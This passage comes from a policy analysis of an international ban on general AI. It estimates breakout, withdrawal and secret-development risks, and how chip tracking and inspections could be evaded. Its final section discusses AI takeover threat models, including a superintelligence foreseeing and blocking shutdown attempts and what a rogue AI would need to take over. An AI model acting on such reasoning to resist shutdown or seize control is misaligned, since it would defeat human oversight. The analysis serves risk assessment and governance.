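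| Efficiency growth under the ban | Earliest breakout | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 times a year | Year 20 | About 0% |
| 1.6 times a year | Year 13 | 35% |
| 2 times a year | Year 9 | 83% |
| 3 times a year | Year 6 | 100%, by year 14 |

If research restrictions have a 75% chance of holding growth to 1.36 times a year, and growth reaches 1.6 times a year when they fail, the chance of breakout over 20 years is about 9%, or 0.5% a year. If the restrictions have a 50% chance of holding, and growth reaches 2 times a year when they fail, the chance is 42%, or nearly 3% a year. A range of 0.5% to 3% a year is therefore reasonable for a freeze with serious research restrictions. The risk would be lower if inspectors halted suspicious runs, and higher if joined systems weren't classified as general.

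On these assumptions, the yearly chance of a breakout is close to zero for most of the first decade and well above the average later. A late breakout restores less risk within a 20-year period than an early one, but its full effect matters to anyone who wants the ban to last longer. Without research restrictions, a yearly chance is the wrong description, because at a rate of 3 times a year the limit stops working at some point between year 6 and year 14.

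The range also assumes that regulators treat superhuman coding systems as general. If those systems stay legal and can do AI research, past rates of progress can't be used to predict future ones, and no upper limit on the yearly chance can be justified.

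## Open violations, withdrawal and collapse of the ban

A ban can also fail openly. A capable state may refuse to join, a member may announce its withdrawal, or members may let the agreement expire. Other governments at least know when this happens and can respond, although some possible responses are themselves dangerous.

### States that never join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. It would still have to get from today's frontier to a dangerous general system, and nobody knows how long that would take. If it took three more years, the country would have such a system about five years after the halt. If takeover risk builds up evenly over 20 years, three quarters of the risk would then come back.

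The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by letting countries that join use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes and having members stop exporting AI chips and chip-making equipment to countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to sign on those terms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a mixed precedent. Finke (2026) recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that 190 states joined it, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and India and Pakistan first demonstrated nuclear weapons after it took effect. Export controls may work better for AI because few companies can make advanced chips.

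Current diplomacy is far from universal membership. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the European Union called for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. Even if the United States and China changed their positions, India, a large nuclear-armed state, might not.

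### Exemptions and weak enforcement

Negotiators may get an agreement by leaving out whatever is hardest to inspect. War on the Rocks, a national-security website, draws this lesson from the nuclear test ban of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed on-site inspections, which would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. The governments settled for a treaty that exempted underground tests.

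The equivalent for AI would be an exemption for military data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities. A defence exemption would make the ban much easier to sign, but it would let armed forces build general systems legally where outsiders could see least. The ban would then cover far less of the takeover risk than the 95% in the earlier example, because the exempted systems could be as capable as the prohibited ones.

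Some members may also do little to enforce the rules at home. Finke notes that parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September. A few careless governments would matter less under an AI ban if they had few chips. The more serious gap in the MIRI draft is that either of the two leaders, the United States or China, could block an inspection of its own territory, because inspecting a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the executive council. The other would presumably treat a veto as an admission of cheating but would have no legal way to get inspectors inside.

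### Terms for leaving

Finke compared the exit terms of nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements. None names conditions that would void the whole treaty. The terms deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The required notice ranges from three months in the Biological Weapons Convention to twelve in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Governments do not always accept each other's reasons for leaving, and many still refuse to recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the NPT.

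Finke recommends that an agreement limiting AI training require four months' notice of withdrawal. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has obtained enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members could still be bound by the limit when the outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

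The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or make them permanently unusable. If it later worked on superintelligence, the remaining members could attack its facilities. These terms protect everyone else, but a government that has decided to leave would have good reason to stop complying without giving notice. Finke's terms are easier to obey but leave other countries much less time to react.

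Even without a withdrawal clause, a member could sometimes leave under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if circumstances changed fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

He also recommends a fixed term of five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke recognises that with a known end date, companies that expect the ban to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a fast start, and lobbyists know exactly when to press governments not to renew it.

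### How long arms treaties last

Finke's survey, together with the history in the MIRI draft, gives a rough idea of how durable such agreements are.

| Treaty | Signed | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | About 14 years | Japan gave notice, after several members had violated it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | 30 years | The United States withdrew |
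| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1987 | 32 years | The United States withdrew, citing Russian violations |
| START | 1991 | About 15 years | Later agreements replaced it |
| New START | 2010 | About 15 years | It expired, after Russia had suspended its participation |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Still in force | North Korea is the only state to have left |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Still in force | Nobody has left, though Russia has admitted a violation |

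The first five treaties limited what great powers themselves could build. They lasted a combined total of about 106 years, and four ended by withdrawal or expiry, which is a failure rate of nearly 4% a year. Including the two surviving treaties lowers the rate to just under 2%. In the worked example for takeover, a ban with a 2% yearly chance of failing removes 63% of the risk over 20 years, and a ban with a 4% chance removes 42%.

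Seven treaties are a very small sample, and the higher rate probably suits a narrow-only regime better. The NPT has lasted partly because it lets the established nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI ban would bind the two leading countries. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which suggests even 4% could be too low. But specialist military AI would partly substitute for general AI, so governments might find a narrow-only regime easier to keep than a ban on all advanced AI. If the regime failed, they could also negotiate a new agreement before anyone had built a prohibited system. A yearly chance of 2% to 4% seems reasonable for open failure, with more uncertainty on the high side.

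A single change of government could be enough to take a country out of the ban. The United States left the Paris Agreement, rejoined it, and began to leave again four years later. The agreement survived because most other countries stayed in, but an AI ban would be unlikely to survive if either the United States or China left.

### What an early end does to the risk

Like the 20-year ban, a ban that lapses after Finke's five years mostly postpones risk. If the takeover risk without a ban is 5%, spread evenly over 20 years, a five-year ban removes about 24% of the risk in that period. Over 25 years, however, the total risk is still about 5% unless safety research has made later development less dangerous. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough.

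This calculation assumes that development resumes at its old pace. It could resume much faster.

### Stored computing capacity

If a ban restricts how people use chips but lets factories keep making them, computing power accumulates. When the ban collapses, developers can use all of it for general AI at once. Tom Davidson calls this stored capacity "dry tinder" in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. He is criticising Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend to governments in *AI 2040*. In their scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, mainly by restricting AI software, while the number of chips keeps growing.

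Davidson is concerned about an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* puts total computing power at about 100 times its current level by 2033, with another 100-fold increase by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the ban collapsed in 2033, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore run 25 times faster and take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the same process would run about 600 times faster and take less than a day. People would have little chance to notice a problem and intervene.

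Software would accumulate as well. Companies in Plan A publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones almost immediately. Davidson adds that during the 2030s more and more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and software to do this, so the pause would become less stable.

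The MIRI draft reduces the software problem by restricting the research itself. Much of the chip problem remains, because the draft keeps existing chips in use and allows new ones under monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a country with large data centres could defy the agreement and build superintelligence before others could stop it.

Stored capacity can greatly reduce a ban's value. In the worked example, a ban with a 2% yearly chance of failure leaves 1.8 points of takeover risk, assuming a failure restores the original 5%. If stored capacity raised the risk after a collapse to 10%, the ban would leave 3.5 points and remove only 30% of the risk. At about 14.5%, nearly three times the original risk, the ban would remove nothing. Safety research during the ban would lower the risk after a collapse. Nobody has measured either effect, but a tripling is not an absurd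 guess for a process that takes days instead of a year.

### Limiting chips instead

The obvious remedy is to limit the chips. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) accepts that one could redesign the scenario to restrict computing power more than algorithms, and adds that this version would be easier to enforce. The limit would not have to be absolute, because the AI Futures Project estimates that k times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about k^0.7 times faster. Doubling the number of chips would therefore speed it up by only about 60%.

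A stricter version would also dismantle most of the stock and the factories. Scher and colleagues suggest that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others far longer to respond. They chose the more permissive rule so that people could keep using existing models.

A low limit on chips would slow the medical and scientific tools that make a narrow-only regime attractive, because specialist systems run on the same chips as general ones. Chip companies and their investors would lose a great deal, and safety researchers would have less computing power for experiments. With fewer legal chips, any hidden ones would also matter more, because a secret project would no longer be tiny by comparison.

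The blogger thezvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that *AI 2040* relies partly on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. This might discourage violations, but it makes the ban depend on threats of force.

### Enforcement by force

Under the MIRI draft, enforcement would normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its facilities with military strikes. A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

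Scher and colleagues consider deterrence central to the agreement, and they state these powers openly because they think deterrence works better when the consequences of a violation are clear. A government would presumably have little reason to pay for a data centre that it expected others to destroy. Less deterrence would be needed if Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are right that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see the incentives differently in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, noting that states are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase their power. A government that thinks so may accept considerable danger to gain that power.

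The MIRI draft cites three precedents for using force: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these cases do not settle whether force could be used against a country that does. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has kept its programme despite sanctions. If China or the United States broke an AI ban, the other would have to choose between tolerating the violation and attacking a nuclear power.

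An attack could also be based on a mistake, because the draft lets a single member attack if it has "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, and the executive council reviews the decision afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack, but a government whose data centres had been attacked might not consider itself bound by that promise, and a non-member would not have made it.

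Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, give some support to this worry. They rate the risk of war as low under a halt, medium under light regulation and high in a world where states hold back each other's AI by threatening sabotage. They argue that such a world stays stable only while governments can see and disrupt rival projects. So a ban that decayed into mutual threats might bring more risk of war than no ban.

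Scher and colleagues mention gentler ways to disable a violator's chips: switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. A false alarm would then lead to financial losses instead of deaths. These methods would also make stored chips less dangerous if the ban collapsed, but governments would have to trust the switches, which engineers have not yet proved secure.

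### How much risk enforcement adds

The risk added by enforcement is the product of three probabilities: that the ban fails openly, that one nuclear power attacks another's AI facilities in response, and that the attack leads to a catastrophic war. Only the first has any historical basis. The high value for the third is President Kennedy's reported estimate, cited by Finke, that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. The remaining figures are guesses.

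| Over 20 years | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban fails openly | 33% | 46% | 56% |
| A nuclear power then attacks another's AI facilities | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| The attack leads to a catastrophic war | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| Added risk, in percentage points | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4.6 |

The high value is more than 200 times the low one, so a narrow range can't be justified. No nuclear power has bombed another's industry to enforce a treaty, and a government's choice would depend on how close it thought the violator was to superintelligence. States might also attack each other's data centres without a ban. The risk of those wars belongs in the baseline, and counting it against the ban would make the ban look worse than it is.

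In the worked example, the ban lowers takeover risk by 3.2 points. It would still clearly reduce overall risk with the middle value for added risk, but would increase overall risk with the high value.

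## Secret development of general AI

A government could also stay in the agreement, pass its inspections and build a general system in secret. The other members would have no withdrawal or lapsed treaty to respond to. A secret breakout takes four steps: someone tries, obtains enough chips and researchers, escapes detection, and reaches a dangerous system before anyone stops the project. If others discover the project but fail to stop it, it becomes an open violation, which the earlier estimate of 2% to 4% a year already includes.

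### Who might try

The United States and China are the most likely to try to develop general AI secretly, because they have the most chips and researchers and the most to fear from each other. Some supporters of a strict ban think neither would cheat, since a government frightened enough to sign would also fear its own secret project. The usual reply is that whatever limit on capability two rivals agree on, each would gain power by slightly exceeding it. Greater fear makes them agree on a lower limit but doesn't remove the incentive to exceed it. The reply seems right at least about modest cheating, since an army might want a better planning model than the rules allow without wanting anything close to superintelligence.

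A narrow-only regime would also make cheating more tempting than Plan A would. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, companies keep training better general models in data centres that both countries audit, and the two governments raise the permitted level of capability together. A secret project with 100,000 chips would trail far behind the legal models and gain little. Under a narrow-only regime, legal general models stop improving, so the same project could eventually have the most capable general system in the world.

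Criminal groups are less likely to develop general AI in secret. A drug cartel has the money and smuggling experience, but it would have to recruit scarce specialists and keep them working for years while most of the world's police forces looked for them.

### How inspectors would look for a secret project

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends watching data-centre construction but relying mainly on tracking chips. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, and they depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and on memory from two or three suppliers. Inspectors could install cameras in the factories, count components at each stage of production and follow every finished chip to a registered data centre. China has its own growing chip industry, so American inspectors would need the same access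 there.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Inspectors would start with sales records and owners' declarations, then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also show their approximate location by exchanging signals with servers at known locations, if engineers can make the chips tamper-resistant. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, write that about 99% of AI computing sits in large data centres that owners could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add at most 1% to the price of a new data centre.

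Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a log of each chip's work, and that inspectors rerun a sample of it to check the log. If the accurate entries account for nearly all the chips' time, too little is left for a prohibited training run. The reruns would need a data centre that both countries trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A simpler method is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data with anything outside the group. Operators could still use the chips to answer users' questions, but couldn't efficiently combine the groups for a large training run.

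Satellite images and power data help find undeclared sites. Epoch AI already estimates the size of American data centres from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. These methods work best on the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart note that over 80% of data-centre electricity goes to computing other than AI, so high power use alone does not identify an AI site. The power needed for a given amount of computing also falls by a factor of about 1.6 each year as chips improve.

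Investigators can also trace chips through records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese procurement records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought. It also used trade data to find 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. This is a small part of the traffic, since American prosecutors allege in a single indictment that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of chips.

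The last method is to ask people. An agreement could promise asylum to whistleblowers and let inspectors interview AI researchers in neutral countries. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* observes that a leak becomes more likely as more people know of a project. Inspectors could focus on a fairly small group, because perhaps a few hundred researchers are critical to progress at the frontier. One member of MIRI's governance team guesses that algorithmic progress would slow to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on it.

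Scher and Thiergart judge that governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews within a year, while most of the technical methods still need years of development. A ban that began soon would therefore rely at first on inspectors, cameras and informants.

### How many chips would stay hidden

The MIRI researcher expects monitoring to catch nearly all new chips and the vast majority of old ones. He guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but says nobody knows. The number should shrink as hidden chips wear out, but there is no good estimate of how long that would take.

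The AI Futures Project estimates how much computing China could divert without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence, assuming China began a year before the agreement and both governments acted competently. Its 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. The United States might still strongly suspect the diversion, and the figures do not account for later discovery.

The two estimates are closer than they appear. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with about 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the whole stock was about 22 million. On that basis, the AI Futures Project's interval is about 22,000 to 310,000, which lies inside the MIRI range. An early ban would leave fewer chips to hide, because the absolute numbers grow with the stock. The project's scenario has 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when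 the same percentages would amount to 200,000 to 2.8 million hidden. Its median is about 1.5 million, though the branch of the scenario that follows a secret Chinese project uses 500,000.

Astral Codex Ten describes the result as American auditors covering 98.5% of China's chips. That is too optimistic if the project's interval is a share of the world's computing rather than China's. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's figures, or 2.8 million according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* If China hid 1.4% of the world total, it would be hiding 11% to 15% of its own chips. The interval also leaves out American cheating. American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so an equally thorough effort to hide chips in the United States could hide more.

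Smugglers have already tested chip tracking, and it has performed poorly. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000, and corrected for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000. The correction for undetected cases is the weakest part, because it assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, a rate that Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

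Smugglers thus moved about twice the share of world computing that the AI Futures Project gives as its upper limit. But the United States had no inspectors in China, and selling the smuggled chips was legal there. Under a ban, China would have to declare them and let inspectors count them. Most are presumably doing commercial work, and their owners would want to keep using them legally. Still, American records could be wrong about a third of China's chips when the ban begins. If China declared nine tenths of the smuggled chips, about 66,000 would stay hidden.

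### What the hidden chips could train

At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for a year perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The table compares hidden clusters with the largest known run of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its last column uses the earlier assumption that a dangerous general system would take between 5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Multiple of the largest 2025 run | Chance that ten years of computing is enough |
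|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (low end of the MIRI guess) | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.3 | 12% |
| 70,000 (middle of the MIRI guess on a logarithmic scale) | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2 | 34% |
| 500,000 (high end) | 8 × 10^27 | 16 | 55% |
| 1.5 million (AI Futures Project median, around 2030) | 2.4 × 10^28 | 47 | 67% |

A secret project would need about three years to repeat what a company did in 2025 if it had the low-end number of hidden chips, and about three weeks if it had the high-end number.

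Raw computing still overstates what such a project could achieve. Nobody would put ten years of work into one training run, because researchers first have to test ideas on smaller models, and many fail. If experiments took four fifths of the chips' time, the final run would have only a fifth of the computing in the table. Chips would also break down, and the project could not easily replace them. The project would also need data, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* mentions the objection that powerful models may have to learn from dealing with customers, which a secret project does not have.

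The ban's research restrictions would also cut the project off from other people's new discoveries. AI companies today draw on papers and software from the whole field, but a secret team would have only the methods published before the ban and whatever it discovered itself. This would slow the team less than it might, because many past innovations took few chips to develop. If the team made training 17% more efficient each year, training would be about five times as efficient after ten years, enough to make up for the computing spent on experiments. The percentages in the last column are therefore reasonable as rough estimates, though the low ones depend on the project having good researchers.

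For Plan A, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group's rule of thumb, that research speed is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power of 0.7, gives a similar answer. In its scenario, about half the world's chips do AI research, so a hidden 1.5% equals 3% of the research computing. At that size, the secret project would need about 12 years to do what everyone else together could do in one.

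The estimates of hidden computing apply to a narrow-only regime with little change, because the methods for finding chips are the same. The decade is less certain. Plan A's pause starts when AI is about to automate its own development, and a ban that began earlier would leave a secret project further to go. The AI Futures Project also estimates, very roughly, that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would reach secret projects because research is published openly under Plan A. A ban on the research itself would deny them that help. But the AI Futures Project expects detection to improve greatly by 2040, with reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects private data, partly because legal AI keeps advancing. A narrow-only regime could develop these tools as specialist systems, but perhaps more slowly.

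Governments would also know less each year about what a secret team might have built. One proposal is for the international authority to run its own closely supervised project, with only as many chips as such a team could plausibly have, to see how far it gets. But the authority would then be building the kind of system the ban exists to prevent, so it would have to stop well short of success, leaving much of the uncertainty in place.

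### Secret weapons programmes under earlier treaties

Several governments have built weapons in secret after promising not to. The record covers only programmes that came to light.

| Programme | Size | Time before clear evidence | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of staff | About 17 years, from 1972 | A senior scientist defected in 1989 |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Thousands of staff | About 10 years, from 1981 | Inspectors got wide access after the Gulf War |
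| Syrian reactor | One site, with North Korean help | About 6 years, from 2001 | Israeli and American intelligence |
| North Korean plutonium | One main site | About 3 years, from 1989 | Inspectors' samples contradicted its declaration |

The Soviet case is the most troubling for a ban on general AI. The Soviet Union sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention with the United States and Britain, and began to expand its biological weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Western governments suspected the cause, but the convention gave them no right to inspect, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Tens of thousands of people kept the secret, or knew too little to reveal it, for another ten years, whereas a secret AI project might need only a few hundred people.

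Inspectors learn little if they see only what a government declares. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre while weapons work went on in buildings there that they didn't enter. In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors with laboratory equipment caught a false declaration within months of their first visit. The agreements Scher and Thiergart have in mind would allow inspectors far more than they had in Iraq, including interviews and access to undeclared sites. However, the MIRI draft's veto over inspections would partly restore the limits inspectors faced in Iraq.

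Together the four programmes ran for about 36 years before clear evidence emerged, so others discovered them at a rate of roughly 11% a year. At that rate, a secret project has a 31% chance of staying hidden for ten years. The true historical rate is lower, because the count leaves out any programme that nobody has found. But most of these treaties had much weaker monitoring than MIRI proposes. About 60% of projects would stay hidden for ten years if the yearly chance of detection were 5%, and about 11% would if it were 20%.

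Governments can also wrongly conclude that a secret programme exists. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because its intelligence agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq still had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. AI chips are small and have many lawful uses, so ambiguous evidence would be common, and acting on a false alarm about a nuclear power could do more harm than the suspected project would have done.

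### Whether governments would accept the inspections

The MIRI team is optimistic about verification mainly because it expects governments to want it badly. The team thinks leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would spend billions on monitoring and accept inspectors in places now closed to foreigners. If a method proved too weak, they would agree to a more intrusive one. The team therefore sees political will as the obstacle and considers the physical problem manageable.

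But better verification may also reveal more information that is valuable to a rival. An inspector who can read a company's code can learn its trade secrets, and a map of a country's data centres is also a list of targets for a future war. A government might therefore reject an agreement because its inspections would be effective, even if it did not intend to cheat. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban faced the same problem.

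Secret development is a bigger problem for a narrow-only regime than for a complete halt. Armed forces could lawfully keep building specialist systems for targeting or code-breaking, and they would run them on the same chips that can train a general model. To check that a military cluster is doing only narrow work, an inspector would have to learn something about that work. A rule that the chips stay switched off would be the easiest to verify, but it would also give up the benefits that a narrow-only regime is meant to keep.

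Scher and Thiergart propose ways for inspections to reveal less. Countries could build AI data centres away from military bases. Secure hardware might confirm that a chip ran only approved code without showing the code, and a jointly built AI system could examine secret material and report only whether it complies. They estimate that some of these tools would take one to four years to develop, and they doubt that today's chips are secure enough to resist a determined state. Until such tools exist, negotiators would have to choose between exposing military secrets and exempting military sites from inspection. Exempting even 5% of the 2025 chip stock would leave 1.1 million H100-equivalents uninspected, more than twice the high end of the MIRI guess for hidden chips.

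The optimists' argument is strongest if leaders believe in the danger. A ban is likely to begin only if they do, so inspectors might get good access at first. But that belief could fade after ten years without an incident, and a new government might then see the inspections mainly as foreign spying.

### The probability of a secret breakout

Only two of the four steps have estimates based on numbers. The chance of escaping detection comes from the historical rate, and the chance of having enough computing power comes from the table of hidden clusters. The other two estimates are guesses, informed slightly by the Soviet Union's decision to cheat. The table assumes a ten-year project and a 20-year ban.

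| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| The project obtains enough chips and researchers | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| It escapes detection for ten years | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| It reaches a dangerous general system | 12% | 34% | 55% |
| All four | 0.07% | 2.6% | 21% |

The middle result is about 0.13% a year, and the high result is about 1.2%. In the worked example, where the ban covers 4.75 points of takeover risk, a secret breakout would restore at most 0.12 points in the middle case and 1.0 in the high case. An open failure rate of 2% a year would restore about 1.6 points. On these numbers, secret projects, a frequent objection to a ban, threaten it less than withdrawal does, and probably less than legal systems that grow more general.

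The high column deserves some weight because the steps are not independent. A government that expects to escape detection is more likely to try, and a government that tries is likely to have plenty of chips and a capable secret service. Several countries might also try at once. Military exemptions would push both the second and third steps toward their high values.

The yearly figures also don't show that the chance of a secret breakout is close to zero at first, because a project that starts when the ban does would need years to finish, and greatest toward the end. If the ban lasted 40 years instead of 20, more projects would have time to finish, and better training methods would reduce the number of chips they needed. But inspectors would also have longer to find the hidden chips, and many of those chips would have failed, although a state with its own factories might by then have found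 a way to replace them.

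## Whether states with only narrow systems could stop a rogue general AI

If someone builds a general AI despite the ban, the states that complied will have only narrow systems with which to stop it. The earlier calculations assumed that such a breakout would bring back the takeover risk the ban had removed. The risk would be lower than that if the complying states could contain the new system, and higher if a world without general AI were easier to overpower. Whether the AI would succeed corresponds to the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, that power-seeking AI systems go on to disempower almost all of humanity. He gave that premise a 40% probability, without assuming a ban.

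Complying states would be limited to narrow systems only if the ban rolled back existing general models. Under a freeze, they could still use those models, which would be weaker than the rogue system but could help find software flaws, analyse an attack and plan a response.

### Four kinds of breakout

Whether states with only narrow systems could stop a rogue general AI depends on who controls it and how capable it is. No state has faced a rogue general AI, so the ratings below are judgments.

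| Who controls it | Roughly human ability | Strongly superhuman |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile state | Good prospects for defence: the state gains a large extra workforce, but has cities and an economy to lose | Uncertain: retaliation still threatens the state, unless its AI finds a way to disarm its rivals |
| No one | Fairly good if people notice early: the AI depends on computers that they own and can switch off | Poor: the AI has no population to protect and can probably foresee attempts to shut it down |

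An AI of human ability could still be much stronger than one person because it could run as many copies. If each copy needed ten H100-equivalents, the 500,000 hidden chips at the upper end of MIRI's guess would run 50,000 copies around the clock. That would be a formidable hacking organisation, though small compared with the armed forces, police and engineers of the complying states.

The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that an off-switch could be invaluable against a human-level AI, but that a superintelligence could probably stop people from using it. The post adds that if alignment is still unsolved, an early AI with its own goals may hesitate to build a more capable successor because it can't be sure the successor would share them. This could give defenders time. But the AI could still make exact copies of itself without worrying that their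 goals would differ, and a government that controlled it might order it to build the successor anyway.

Defenders may not know who or what is behind an AI attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND, describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible and had spread as far as it had in the scenario, an effective response might be nearly impossible with current capabilities.

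A ban could make it harder to find out who is responsible. A government that lost control of an illegal AI could help others most by handing over the AI's code and the location of its chips, but it would first have to admit the violation. A government still in control of its AI could pretend to have lost control. Threats of retaliation are useful against a government that is pretending, but they could discourage one that has lost control from asking for help.

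### What favours the defenders

If someone secretly broke the ban, the complying states would still have nearly all the world's computing power, industry and weapons. Even 500,000 hidden chips would be only about 2.3% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025. But American companies own most of the world's AI chips, so if the United States openly built a general AI, the remaining members would have less computing power than the violator.

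An AI that wanted to dominate the world would also need factories, energy, and robots or people willing to work for it. A secret project has few of these, and inspectors could spot a large new industrial complex in satellite images. Governments could then attack the complex with ordinary weapons, possibly long before the AI had an army.

RAND's work on human extinction supports the view that an AI would have a lot to do. Michael Vermeer, a scientist there, and two colleagues asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. They did not ask whether it would try. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer reports these findings:

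- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world.
- Engineered pathogens are a plausible route to extinction, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone. Much stronger greenhouse gases could, but the AI would have to arrange the production of hundreds of megatons without monitors noticing.

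Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, enough influence over people to get help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep going without human support.

Narrow systems could make three of the four harder to obtain. Programs that find and repair software flaws would protect power stations and weapons from takeover. Screening programs could check orders at companies that make DNA, so that an AI could not simply buy the parts of a pathogen. Other systems could look for unusual payments, electricity use or purchases of machinery, which might reveal the AI's human helpers and its attempts to do without them.

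But extinction is a stricter test than takeover. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, points out that an AI that had already taken control could take its time and would not need advanced technology to cause extinction. Past genocides show how easily a ruler can kill a population with simple means. The obstacles Vermeer describes therefore protect people mainly while they are still in control, so the question for a ban is whether narrow defences can prevent a takeover.

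### What favours the attacker

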